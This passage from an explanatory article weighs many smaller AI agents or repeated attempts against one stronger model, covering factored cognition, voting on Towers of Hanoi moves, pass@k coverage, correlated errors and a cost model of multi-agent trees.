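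This theorem doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture about circuits, but it holds for transformers only if they explore in this way. Mirtaheri and colleagues say that this assumption has no direct theoretical backing, but they offer experiments to support it. They trained small transformers on networks of five junctions that also had dead ends. A model that learned to write out a full search, including its wrong turns, found a valid route every time. One that learned to write only the final path found a valid route 11 percent of the time, and one that learned to write only the shortest path never did. Larger language models showed a similar pattern and needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance. Once the chains were long enough, though, adding more of them became the more efficient way to improve.

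These theorems concern runs that cannot share what they find. The task is parallel in the sense of complexity theory, so a group whose members communicate can solve it quickly. Each worker can join two pieces of path that share an end, and in the next round the workers join the longer pieces. A path of 1,000 links takes about ten rounds, although every round requires communication. The exponential penalty applies to many isolated attempts, so it is not evidence that a well-organised group would fail.

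### Cutting thought into small pieces

Some researchers hope that organisation of this kind will work for almost any hard problem. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used this idea to design a training method he called iterated amplification. A person splits a question that is too hard to answer alone into smaller ones, gives these to copies of an AI assistant and combines their answers. Developers then train a new assistant to give directly the answer that the whole team would have given. The cycle repeats with copies of the new assistant and harder questions. Christiano wanted to train AI on tasks that people cannot check directly while keeping each step under human judgement. The method also turns scaling out into scaling up, because each new assistant has to do alone what previously took a team.

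If the splitting works, it saves a lot of time. Suppose each question divides into ten, four times over, and every split, answer and combination takes 15 minutes. The team does about 3,000 hours of work but finishes in two and a quarter hours. It can only finish that quickly if the 10,000 smallest questions are independent. If each depended on the one before, answering them would take over 100 days. Training an assistant to reproduce the result in one quick pass could also fail, since its fixed number of layers limits how much serial work it can do in that pass.

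Ought, a research organisation, set out to test whether people who each see only a small piece of a problem can solve it together, an idea it called factored cognition. Its *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) reported only informal trials, in which one person did all the splitting. Ought planned a test with about five participants to learn how much harder the work becomes when nobody sees the whole problem. By December it was building two web applications for such trials, according to its *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018). Mosaic required participants to break questions into further questions, while Relay left the method open so that Ought could find out what strategies people would choose.

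In a later trial, Ought asked people to judge arguments instead of solving problems. It wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. Participants identified some bad arguments by their implausible steps. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. In a comment on Evans's announcement, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, the computer engineer Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem conclusive and that he could find no follow-up. Ought later turned to splitting research questions among language models.

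Critics of factored cognition argue that an insight is often a matter of seeing how distant facts fit together, which requires one mind to hold all of them at once. Suppose the solution to a problem depends on two facts out of 1,000, and nobody knows which two. If ten workers take 100 facts each, no worker has both facts for about 90 percent of the possible pairs. One method of putting every pair in front of someone uses 190 workers, still with 100 facts each. The same method takes about 4,000 workers if the insight needs three facts, and about two million if it needs five.

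Supporters reply that workers need not divide the facts blindly, because they can pass on summaries, sort facts by relevance and reuse earlier answers, much as a mathematician uses a theorem without rereading its proof. Supporters also consider small trials with volunteers a poor test, because the proposal relies on far larger teams and on automating much of the splitting. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, add that everything a language model does consists of tiny operations on a chip. They hope that problems can also be usefully divided into pieces larger than those operations but smaller than the whole task.

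It is little reassurance that a task can be divided somehow, just as a person who could work through a superintelligent program with pencil and paper would be no substitute for it. Someone has to find a division that is efficient enough to use, and finding it may take the same insight that the division was supposed to replace. Summaries help only if their writers can tell which details will matter later. Critics also point out that a general method for training AI must work on most real problems, so a few successes would not be enough.

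### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result in favour of dividing work into small pieces comes from the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the rules, a procedure for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position. It returned the next move and the new position, which went to the next call.

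The model made a mistake on roughly one move in a thousand. At that rate, a single pass through the puzzle would contain about a thousand errors, and its chance of containing none is effectively zero. The system therefore asked for several answers to each move and accepted the first to get k votes ahead of every other. If an attempt is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, the chance of accepting the right move is

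p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The table uses this formula to find the lead that gives a 95 percent chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error.

| Errors per attempt | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 10 |

A model that errs a hundred times as often needs little more than three times as many votes, and the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. But the pieces have to be small, because if each call had to produce 10,000 moves, two attempts would rarely agree in full. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the cost would then be about 15,000 times higher, according to the formula in Meyerson and colleagues.

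With a lead of three, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The run cost about $3,500, or a third of a cent per move, according to *Ingest*, a summary of the paper. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the more expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they made no mistakes, because the puzzle needs at least a million calls with any model.

Voting works only if different attempts make different mistakes. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. But in the full puzzle some moves were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting because the model repeatedly misread which disk was on top of a peg. The system discarded very long answers, which were wrong about a tenth of the time, and answers in the wrong format. This reduced the number of moves where several attempts failed together.

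Dividing the puzzle made the system reliable, but the moves still had to be made in order because each one starts from the position left by the one before. The votes on a single move can run in parallel. If each move takes five seconds, a million moves take about two months.

Meyerson and colleagues describe the result as a solution that no single agent could reach. That is true only of agents without tools, because an agent that can write and run code could list every move with a short program. The researchers accept this and say they chose the puzzle to test how reliably models carry out long tasks. Cognizant, the company behind the research, describes the achievement in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as "flawless execution of a known plan".

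The known plan removes most of what makes long projects hard. Every call received the same correct procedure, so no agent had to work out what to do or how to divide the task. The position of 20 disks fits in a few lines and contains everything the next agent needs, whereas an engineer who takes over a half-finished design may need to know why earlier versions failed. Each move has one right answer, so votes are easy to count. The researchers also knew every correct position beforehand, so they could measure the error rate before paying for the full run.

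Voting can do harm when a step requires an idea that the model usually misses. If 40 percent of attempts give the right answer and 60 percent give the same wrong one, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of accepting the right answer from 40 to 23 percent, and requiring a larger lead reduces it further.

In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents multiply two long numbers by proposing ways to divide each problem and voting on them. The system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers, well above the rate for a single call to the same model. The agents found the division themselves, but multiplication has a standard method that will have appeared many times in any model's training data.

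## Many separate attempts by a smaller model

In the simplest form of scaling out, many copies of a model try the same task separately, and a verifier (a test, proof checker or judge) picks out a right answer if any copy has found one. The copies can run at the same time, so with enough chips fifty attempts take hardly longer than one.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happens in the others. It fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

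1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.02, 50 attempts produce at least one success 64 percent of the time. For small p, a 95 percent chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts, which is 150 here.

### When tasks differ in difficulty

The formula describes one task, but a benchmark score is an average over many. A model that scores 2 percent may have a 2 percent chance of solving each task, or a 4 percent chance of solving each of half the tasks and no chance of solving the rest. The table shows the share of tasks the model solves at least once, which researchers call coverage.

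| Attempts per task | p = 0.02 on every task | p = 0.04 on half, p = 0 on half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 43.5% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 50.0% |

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that using the average p in the formula overstates coverage whenever tasks differ in difficulty. Coverage can approach but never exceed the share of tasks with p above zero.

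In the mixed case, each failure is also evidence that the model can't solve the task. After 50 failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds has dropped from 2 percent to about 0.5 percent, while the chance on a new task is still 2 percent. The number of tasks solved therefore depends on how a limited number of attempts is divided among them. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) calculates how many tasks a model solves in a fixed number of attempts if it works on each task until it succeeds. With these numbers, such a model would solve one task on average and then use all its remaining attempts on an impossible one.

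*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a model with 2 billion parameters went from 0.02 percent with one attempt to 7.1 percent with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, an open model solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt.

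But the eight models of the Pythia family solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem, although one of them reached 57 percent coverage on competition mathematics. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code. Even 10,000 failures on a problem cannot prove that p is zero, because they would also be likely if p were one in 100,000. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) makes the general point that n attempts per task do not determine coverage for more than n attempts, however many tasks the benchmark has. Extending the curve therefore requires an assumption about the hardest tasks.

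Those tasks also determine how quickly returns fall. If p is 0.02 for every task, every 34 further attempts halve the share of unsolved tasks. Bay and Yearick show that if difficulty varies widely, each halving can instead require multiplying the number of attempts by a constant factor. That factor is about ten for one plausible spread of difficulty, so three halvings take about a thousand times as many attempts.

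Repeated attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one, but they do not make any single attempt better. If a solution depends on an idea or a fact that the model practically never produces, running more copies only produces more failures. A long task can also be practically impossible for the model, even when each step is fairly easy. If a task requires 20 choices and the model gets each one right half the time, its chance of getting them all right in one attempt is about one in a million. With 40 such choices, the chance is about one in a trillion.

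### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

The calculations so far assume that the verifier makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of wrong ones, and that the user takes the first answer it accepts. The table shows the results for the mixed set of tasks, half with p = 0.04 and half with p = 0.

| Attempts allowed | User gets a right answer | User gets a wrong answer | Verifier accepts nothing |
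|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 9% | 75% |
| 50 | 37% | 29% | 34% |
| 200 | 40% | 53% | 7% |

Going from 50 to 200 attempts adds 3 points of right answers and 24 points of wrong ones. Most of the extra errors come from the impossible tasks, where a perfect verifier would have rejected everything. On tasks that the model can solve, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

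where f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. With f at 1 percent, this is 96 percent when p is 0.2, but only 17 percent when p is 0.002. Extra attempts mainly add tasks on which right answers are rare, so a verifier needs to become more accurate as the number of attempts grows.

Software tests are imperfect verifiers. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same solution. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. A developer with a new bug may not have a test for it yet.

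When there is no test, one option is a vote, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. A right answer that appears 30 percent of the time will usually win if the wrong answers are scattered, but will usually lose if one wrong answer appears 40 percent of the time. Coverage after 20 attempts is 99.9 percent in both cases.

Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers by a model with one billion parameters to each of 500 mathematics problems. One attempt was right about 27 percent of the time, and voting raised this to 45 percent, with little improvement after about 64 attempts. Coverage reached 88 percent, so on nearly half the problems the model had produced the right answer but the vote did not choose it. Repeated runs of the same model showed almost no change in its success rate on a given problem, so the vote did not stall because some runs went badly as a whole. It stalled because the model favoured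 particular wrong answers. (When different models vote, shared errors become a separate problem.)

Another option is a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. On mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues tried both this and voting. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, while the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. The reward model may have been weak. The researchers read 105 chains of reasoning that ended in the right answer to simpler problems and found that over 90 percent were sound, so a better reward model would have had good reasoning to detect.

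Newer results also depend heavily on the information available to the judge. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested models on finding where to click on a computer screen. At least one of eight attempts was right 5 to 11 percentage points more often than the model's single best guess. Choosing the most central of the eight changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points, because the right spot often appeared only once or twice among them.

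*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compared automatic judges of agents' work. A judge that read only the agent's final response never scored above 0.70 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false approvals and missed successes. When a judge using GPT-5.6 Sol also inspected what the agent had done, 94 percent of its approvals were correct. That percentage would fall if the judge were judging hundreds of mostly failed attempts.

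Checks can be very effective when a task comes with worked examples. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) describes a system for solving puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. The system wrote programs to express the rule and tested them on the example pairs. This check achieved about 95 percent of what a perfect choice among the programs would have, so the difficulty was in producing a correct program. Letting the system look for new patterns after a failure raised its score from 57.5 to 67.3 percent and its cost from $0.25 to $0.62 per puzzle. Those later attempts were not independent, because they used information about earlier failures.

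### How many attempts a larger model is worth

Suppose an attempt by a large model costs c times as much as one by a small model and succeeds with probability P. For the same money, the small model gets c attempts. With a perfect verifier, it does at least as well on a task if its own chance of success is at least

1 − (1 − P)^(1/c)

| Cost of one large-model attempt | Small model's p needed to match P = 50% | Small model's p needed to match P = 90% |
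|---|---|---|
| 2.5 small-model attempts | 24% | 60% |
| 10 small-model attempts | 7% | 21% |
| 50 small-model attempts | 1.4% | 4.5% |

These thresholds are low when the price gap is wide, but the small model has to meet them on the tasks in question, and a good average on easier tasks does not help. Longer tasks make them harder to meet, so no fixed number of small-model attempts matches one large-model attempt. If the small model gets each of 20 steps right half the time and the large one gets each right 90 percent of the time, one large-model attempt has the same chance of success as about 130,000 small-model attempts. For 40 steps the figure is about 16 billion.

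Board games were an early way to measure this trade. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, note that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over a hundred million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman play in Go, a more complex game, while examining far fewer, because its trained networks picked out promising moves and evaluated the resulting positions.

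*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes and varied how many continuations each one searched before moving. Using ten times as much computing in training allowed the same level of play with about one-fifteenth as much computing during play, until there was no search left to remove. The extra training reduces total computing if the searches would otherwise use more than about ten times as much as the original training. These figures apply to a search in which each step uses the results of earlier ones, which is more efficient than separate attempts.

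Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's computing won about two thirds of the games. The odds would be the same if each player drew random numbers, with the quantity proportional to its computing, and the highest number won. By that comparison, being better at Hex would be equivalent to having more attempts at a good strategy, though Jones says the match may be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for Connect Four and Pentago, where skill also grows smoothly with training.

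Brown and colleagues compared Llama 3 language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters at equal inference computing. The smaller model always had higher coverage on two sets of mathematics word problems and a set of formal proofs. The larger one was almost always better on competitive programming. They noticed that coverage curves within a model family had similar shapes but started at different points. If the shapes were identical, one attempt by the larger model would equal a fixed number of attempts by the smaller one on a given benchmark. The larger model uses about nine times as much computing per token, so that number would be below nine for the word problems and above nine for programming.

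The weaker model looked even better on price at the time. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per problem by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6 percent for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51. The comparison used the benchmark's own tests to pick out the DeepSeek model's successes. Brown and colleagues add that a provider can run many attempts at one prompt more cheaply than the same number of unrelated requests, since the attempts can share the work of processing the prompt.

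Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, included the cost of training. They compared a small model that used extra inference with one about 14 times as large that answered once, on competition mathematics. A model M times as large costs M times as much to train and M times as much per token. If R is the number of tokens users will generate for each token of training data, the small model can spend the savings on multiplying its inference by

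M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

With M = 14, this is about 260 when R is 0.16, but only 16 when R is 22. The small model did better on easy and medium questions, and on a wider range of questions when use was light. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little and the larger model won. The result somewhat favours the small model, because the researchers had trained it specially to revise answers and judge steps. They also used 2,048 attempts at each question to sort the questions by difficulty, and did not count that compute.

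A customer choosing between two models that are already trained cannot save on training, so the multiplier is just 14. That is close to the heavy-use case, where the small model kept its advantage only on easier questions.

### Small and large models in 2026

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, from May 2026, reports results much less favourable to small models. It compared the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The larger model scored 64.3 percent with a single chain of reasoning. Every arrangement of the smaller model scored below 53 percent, including some that used more computing. With equal computing, the best arrangement was about 13 percent less accurate than the larger model.

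This seems to contradict the 2024 results for models of the same sizes, but Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, while the 2026 systems had to commit to one answer. Coverage would mean little on multiple-choice questions, since ten random guesses among ten options include the right one 65 percent of the time. The subject also matters, because many MMLU-Pro questions require facts that a small model may lack. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected extra inference to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs. The 2026 researchers also compressed both models to 4 bits per parameter, which may have hurt the smaller one more. Their method of estimating running time probably explains less of the difference. It includes the time to read weights from memory, but by their formulas a token from the larger model still takes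 about nine times as long.

Dong, Hu and colleagues also favour larger models in *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (April 2026), a study of models that read images, but they varied the length of answers instead of the number of attempts. On one Nvidia H100 chip, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote 128 tokens in 2.7 seconds, while one with 2 billion took 4.1 seconds to write 256. If the larger model needs only half as many tokens, it finishes first, but it does about twice as much arithmetic because it has four times the parameters. Which model is more efficient therefore depends on whether one counts time or arithmetic. The larger model is better for a single user waiting for an answer, but a provider that fills its chips with large batches might prefer the smaller one.

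The April and May studies had different results when a large model used a small one's work. In the April study, Dong and colleagues found that reading a small model's reasoning could bring a large model close to the accuracy it reached with its own reasoning. In the May study, a 70-billion-parameter model that combined answers from 8-billion-parameter models scored 52.9 percent, well below its score when working alone. In the April method, the large model reads the small one's reasoning only when their answers continue to differ. The April study also used models closer in size and tasks involving images, so the experiments do not show which of these differences explains the results.

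These are fairly small models by current standards. Developers now sell each generation in several tiers, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna from OpenAI and Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic. Tests of such models usually report scores and costs without giving the cheaper model enough extra attempts to match the more expensive model's cost. The reported costs still give an idea of how many attempts the same money would buy.

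The price of one attempt by a larger model often buys only a few by a smaller one. At the prices in *GameLogicBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 costs 2.5 times as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5. *CFAgentBench* (2026) estimates that the same volume of text would cost $57 with Opus 4.8 and $12 with Haiku 4.5, a ratio of almost five. Cheaper models may also use more tokens. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a set of everyday agent tasks, an attempt cost $0.63 with Opus 4.6 and $0.47 with Sonnet 4.6, so the price of one Opus attempt did not cover two by Sonnet. Sonnet solved 68.3 percent of the tasks in all three attempts and Opus solved 70.8 percent, so Sonnet is a reasonable choice even without repeated attempts.

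A weaker model can even cost more to run. On the long computer tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 cost about $26 per task and GPT-5.5 about $21, although GPT-5.4 passed far fewer tasks. GPT-5.4 needed 302 rounds of work per task, compared with 208 for GPT-5.5.

The gap is wider for very small models. In *AgentFloor* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters running on a Mac passed 40 percent of tool-use tasks, while GPT-5 passed 61 percent. Based on the reported costs per passed task, the small model could make about 100 attempts for the price of one by GPT-5. If it had a 40 percent chance on every task, a few attempts at each would overtake GPT-5. But if the 40 percent are mostly tasks it can always do, extra attempts would add little.

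Results on software with formal proofs suggest that hard tasks can be like this. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), six models wrote programs with computer-checkable proofs of correctness. On the hardest group of 62 problems, GPT-5.4 solved 12, and the other five models together solved none that it had missed. The verifier was about as good as verifiers get, so the models were limited by their ability to find solutions. Each model had about ten calls per problem, so thousands of attempts might have found more.

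A user who has a reliable way to check answers can try the small model first and call the large one only if the small model's answer fails. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) calculates that if the large model costs r times as much, this saves money whenever the small model's answers pass more than 1/r of the time. For example, if the large model costs ten times as much and the small model's answers pass 20 percent of the time, the average cost is 10 percent lower than if the user always called the large model.

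Selective checking can also improve a single agent at little extra cost. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a small judge that compared alternative actions at 3.4 percent of a coding agent's steps. This raised the share of problems solved from 75.5 to 77.2 percent and increased the cost by 9 percent. Checking every step cost much more without consistent gains.

When users cannot check each answer, they need a model that is right nearly every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at about 13 cents, while GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth. But Astra ranked second and Sol third by cost per task solved all 20 times. A model with a 95 percent chance of success on a task has only a 36 percent chance of succeeding in all 20 runs, compared with 82 percent for a model with a 99 percent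 chance on each run.

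## A mathematical model of when a group beats one stronger agent

When a group can't test which answer is right, it has to combine its members' answers, usually by voting or averaging. The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is right, and each member independently picks the right one with a probability p above one half. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority's chance of being right then rises as the group grows, and approaches 100 percent.

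If three members are each right 60 percent of the time, all three are right in 21.6 percent of cases and exactly two in 43.2 percent, so the majority is right in 64.8 percent. For any odd number of members N, the majority's chance of being right is the sum of

C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

over every k from (N + 1)/2 to N, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of N. With 101 members, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If p is below one half, the theorem works in reverse, and a large group is almost certainly wrong.

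These returns are strongly superlinear if measured by the average number of questions between errors. A majority of 101 such members is wrong on about one question in 50, and a majority of 1,001 is wrong on less than one in a billion. With about ten times as many members, the group goes more than ten million times as long between errors. But this depends entirely on the errors being independent.

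Independent voters also disagree often. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time. The majority is right in more than 99.999 percent of cases, but at least two advisers are on each side about 61 percent of the time. If 20 agents nearly always agree, they are either much more than 90 percent accurate or making the same mistakes.

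### How shared errors break the theorem

Copies of a model have the same training, so they tend to get the same questions wrong. The table compares independent voters with copies that are right 90 percent of the time on half the questions and 30 percent of the time on the other half. A single voter averages 60 percent accuracy in both cases.

| Voters | Right 60% of the time on every question | Right 90% of the time on half, 30% on half |
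|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 54% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% |

When many copies vote, the group picks whatever answer the copies usually give. Voting therefore raises accuracy on the easy half but lowers it on the hard half, and the group ends up less accurate than one copy.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's two conditions are in tension, as they are for the copies. On any one question, the copies' errors are independent, but on the hard questions each copy is wrong more often than right. Across all the questions, each copy is right more often than wrong, but the errors are no longer independent. They conclude that the infallibility of huge groups is an artefact of unjustified premises, and defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable. That claim also requires a limit on how often the members are wrong together, since reliability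 falls as the group grows in the last column of the table.

The shared-error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly agents fail together. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they all fail on exactly the same questions. For copies of one model, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) calculates ρ as the variance of the success rate across questions, divided by P × (1 − P), where P is the average success rate. In the example, ρ is 0.09 / 0.24, or about 0.38.

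A standard formula from survey statistics converts N correlated agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, 30 agents are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than two. In general, the limit is 1/ρ. But the effective number measures how much the share of votes varies, not how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that shared causes permanently limit a vote's accuracy only if they can push the whole group below chance. If the copies were right 55 percent of the time on the hard half instead of 30 percent, their errors would still be correlated, but a large enough vote would get nearly everything right.

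Real models share many errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters in teams of up to 30 copies. On questions with right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 and averaged 0.78, which limits a team to the equivalent of about 1.3 independent agents. Going from 2 to 30 voters improved accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. On rough numerical estimates, ρ ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, and averaging the estimates of five copies reduced the typical error by about 6 percent. About 87 percent of the squared error came from mistakes that all copies of a model shared, so even an infinite team could remove only the other 13 percent.

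These figures may be too pessimistic for models that reason before they answer, because the researchers asked the models to answer first. Two models reasoned first anyway. Their errors were less correlated, and voting among 30 copies raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points.

Asking one model in different ways also gives only partly independent votes. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three methods of classifying speakers at council meetings, all based on the same model. The methods were right 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 percent of the time. A majority vote of the three was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent if their errors had been independent.

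Mixing models from different developers reduces ρ, but a vote can still do worse than the best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar size and found that ρ was 0.54 on right-or-wrong questions. The vote was 7.8 points more accurate than the average member and 2.5 points less accurate than the best one. On numerical estimates, where ρ was 0.61, the combined answer was better than the best member's. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

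The correlation ρ can also change as a team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) show in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that the effective number of agents grows linearly only if ρ falls at least as fast as 1/N. If ρ falls more slowly, the effective number grows sublinearly, and if ρ stays constant, it reaches a ceiling. They tested 44 combinations of model, task and method. Changing how the agents communicated did not get a team past that ceiling, and mixing model families was the only change that did.

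### Adding costs and communication

Even a group with independent errors may be a worse purchase than one stronger agent at the same price. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, by Liu and colleagues, compares these options, called scaling out and scaling up, under four simplifying assumptions about agents that all estimate the same number.

First, thinking for longer reduces an agent's error. If an agent uses x tokens, its average squared error is c × x^(−β), where c is a constant. At β = 0.4, using ten times as many tokens divides the squared error by 2.5. Second, messages lose information, so each report adds a random error with variance σ². Longer reports have a smaller σ². Third, the errors of any two agents that report to the same coordinator have correlation ρ. Fourth, a coordinator can read only a limited amount of text, called its context window. If it can read 100,000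 tokens and each report is 1,000 tokens long, it can use at most 100 reports.

The simplest group is a star, in which every agent reports to one coordinator, who averages the reports. Let v be one agent's squared error. The squared error of an average of N estimates combines N variances of v and N(N − 1) covariances of ρv, all divided by N². With the communication error added, this gives

star: v × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / N) + σ² / N

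As N grows, the squared error approaches ρ × v. At ρ = 0.2, a star cannot reduce the squared error below a fifth of one agent's, even with perfect communication and unlimited context.

In a chain, each agent passes on what it received from the one before. If nobody adds new evidence, each of the L handovers only adds communication error:

chain: v + L × σ²

A chain can still help if its members do further work on the problem, such as looking up a missing fact.

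A tree avoids the context limit by dividing the agents into groups of b. Each group's coordinator averages b reports and passes the result up to the next level, where another coordinator does the same. With groups of five, a three-level tree combines reports from 125 agents, and no coordinator reads more than five reports. Liu and colleagues prove that a coordinator that could read every report directly would never do worse than one that relies on summaries. In their model, hierarchy is therefore useful only because of the context limit.

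### When averaging beats one stronger agent

If communication is perfect, each level of the tree multiplies the squared error by a = ρ + (1 − ρ)/b. After L levels the factor is a^L. Since the tree has N = b^L agents, we can write that factor as N^(−t), where

t = −log(ρ + (1 − ρ)/b) / log b

The exponent t measures how quickly adding agents reduces the error. It is 1 if errors are independent, and it approaches 0 as ρ approaches 1.

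Each agent uses x tokens for thinking, plus c₀ tokens as its share of the communication. If each report is m tokens long, Liu and colleagues put c₀ at 2mb/(b − 1) in a large tree. For groups of five (b = 5), c₀ is 2.5m, because writing and reading each agent's report takes 2m tokens and the reports at higher levels add 0.5m per agent. The calculation leaves out any thinking by the coordinators.

A budget of B tokens therefore pays for B/(x + c₀) agents, and the two options have these squared errors:

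group: c × x^(−β) × ((x + c₀) / B)^t

single agent: c × B^(−β)

As the budget grows, the group's error falls as B^(−t) and the single agent's as B^(−β), so scaling out pays at large budgets if t is greater than β. The best spending per agent is then

x* = β × c₀ / (t − β)

When t is only slightly above β, x* is large, and the group should have fewer, stronger agents. When t is at or below β, the group's predicted result keeps improving as each agent gets more tokens, so one agent should get the whole budget.

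For groups of five with β = 0.4, the dividing line is at ρ = 0.41. If ρ = 0.2, then a is 0.36 and t is 0.63, so a group does better. The best amount of thinking per agent is then about 1.7 times c₀, or about 4,300 tokens with 1,000-token reports. If ρ = 0.5, then a is 0.6 and t is 0.32, so one strong agent does better.

The table shows the group's squared error as a percentage of the squared error of a single agent with the same budget. Every agent in the group thinks for about 4,300 tokens, and communication is perfect. The last column uses the star's formula, in which every pair of agents has the same correlation.

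| Agents | Total tokens | ρ = 0.2 within each group | ρ = 0.5 within each group | ρ = 0.2 between all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34,000 | 82% | 137% | 82% |
| 25 | 169,000 | 56% | 157% | 101% |
| 125 | 845,000 | 39% | 179% | 171% |

The two columns with ρ = 0.2 differ because the tree's formula contains a favourable assumption. Averaging the averages of equal groups gives the same result as averaging everyone at once, so hierarchy alone cannot cancel more errors. But Liu and colleagues apply ρ to the reports that each coordinator receives, at every level, which implies that agents in different groups share fewer errors than agents in the same group. At ρ = 0.2, the correlation between two agents' errors is 0.2 if they are in the same group, 0.07 if their groups report to the same coordinator, and 0.03 if they are further apart.

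That could be realistic if different branches use different models or sources of information. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes in every branch, and then the last column is the better guide. A small group can still help. With ρ = 0.2 between all agents and a budget large enough to make communication overhead negligible, the best group has about six agents, and its squared error is about 32 percent below the single agent's. Larger budgets should go to making those six agents stronger.

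The group wins here even though its returns are sublinear, as in the first section's example. If output is measured as precision (one divided by the squared error), a tenfold budget multiplies the group's output by 4.3 when t is 0.63 and the single agent's by 2.5 when β is 0.4. Averaging could give better than linear returns only if ρ were negative, so that one agent tended to guess too high when another guessed too low. Liu and colleagues do not consider this case, and the negative correlation cannot be strong in a large group, because N agents cannot all have pairwise correlations below −1/(N − 1).

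### The floor set by communication

Imperfect communication eventually stops a tree from improving, because every level adds new errors. Its squared error approaches

σ² / ((b − 1) × (1 − ρ))

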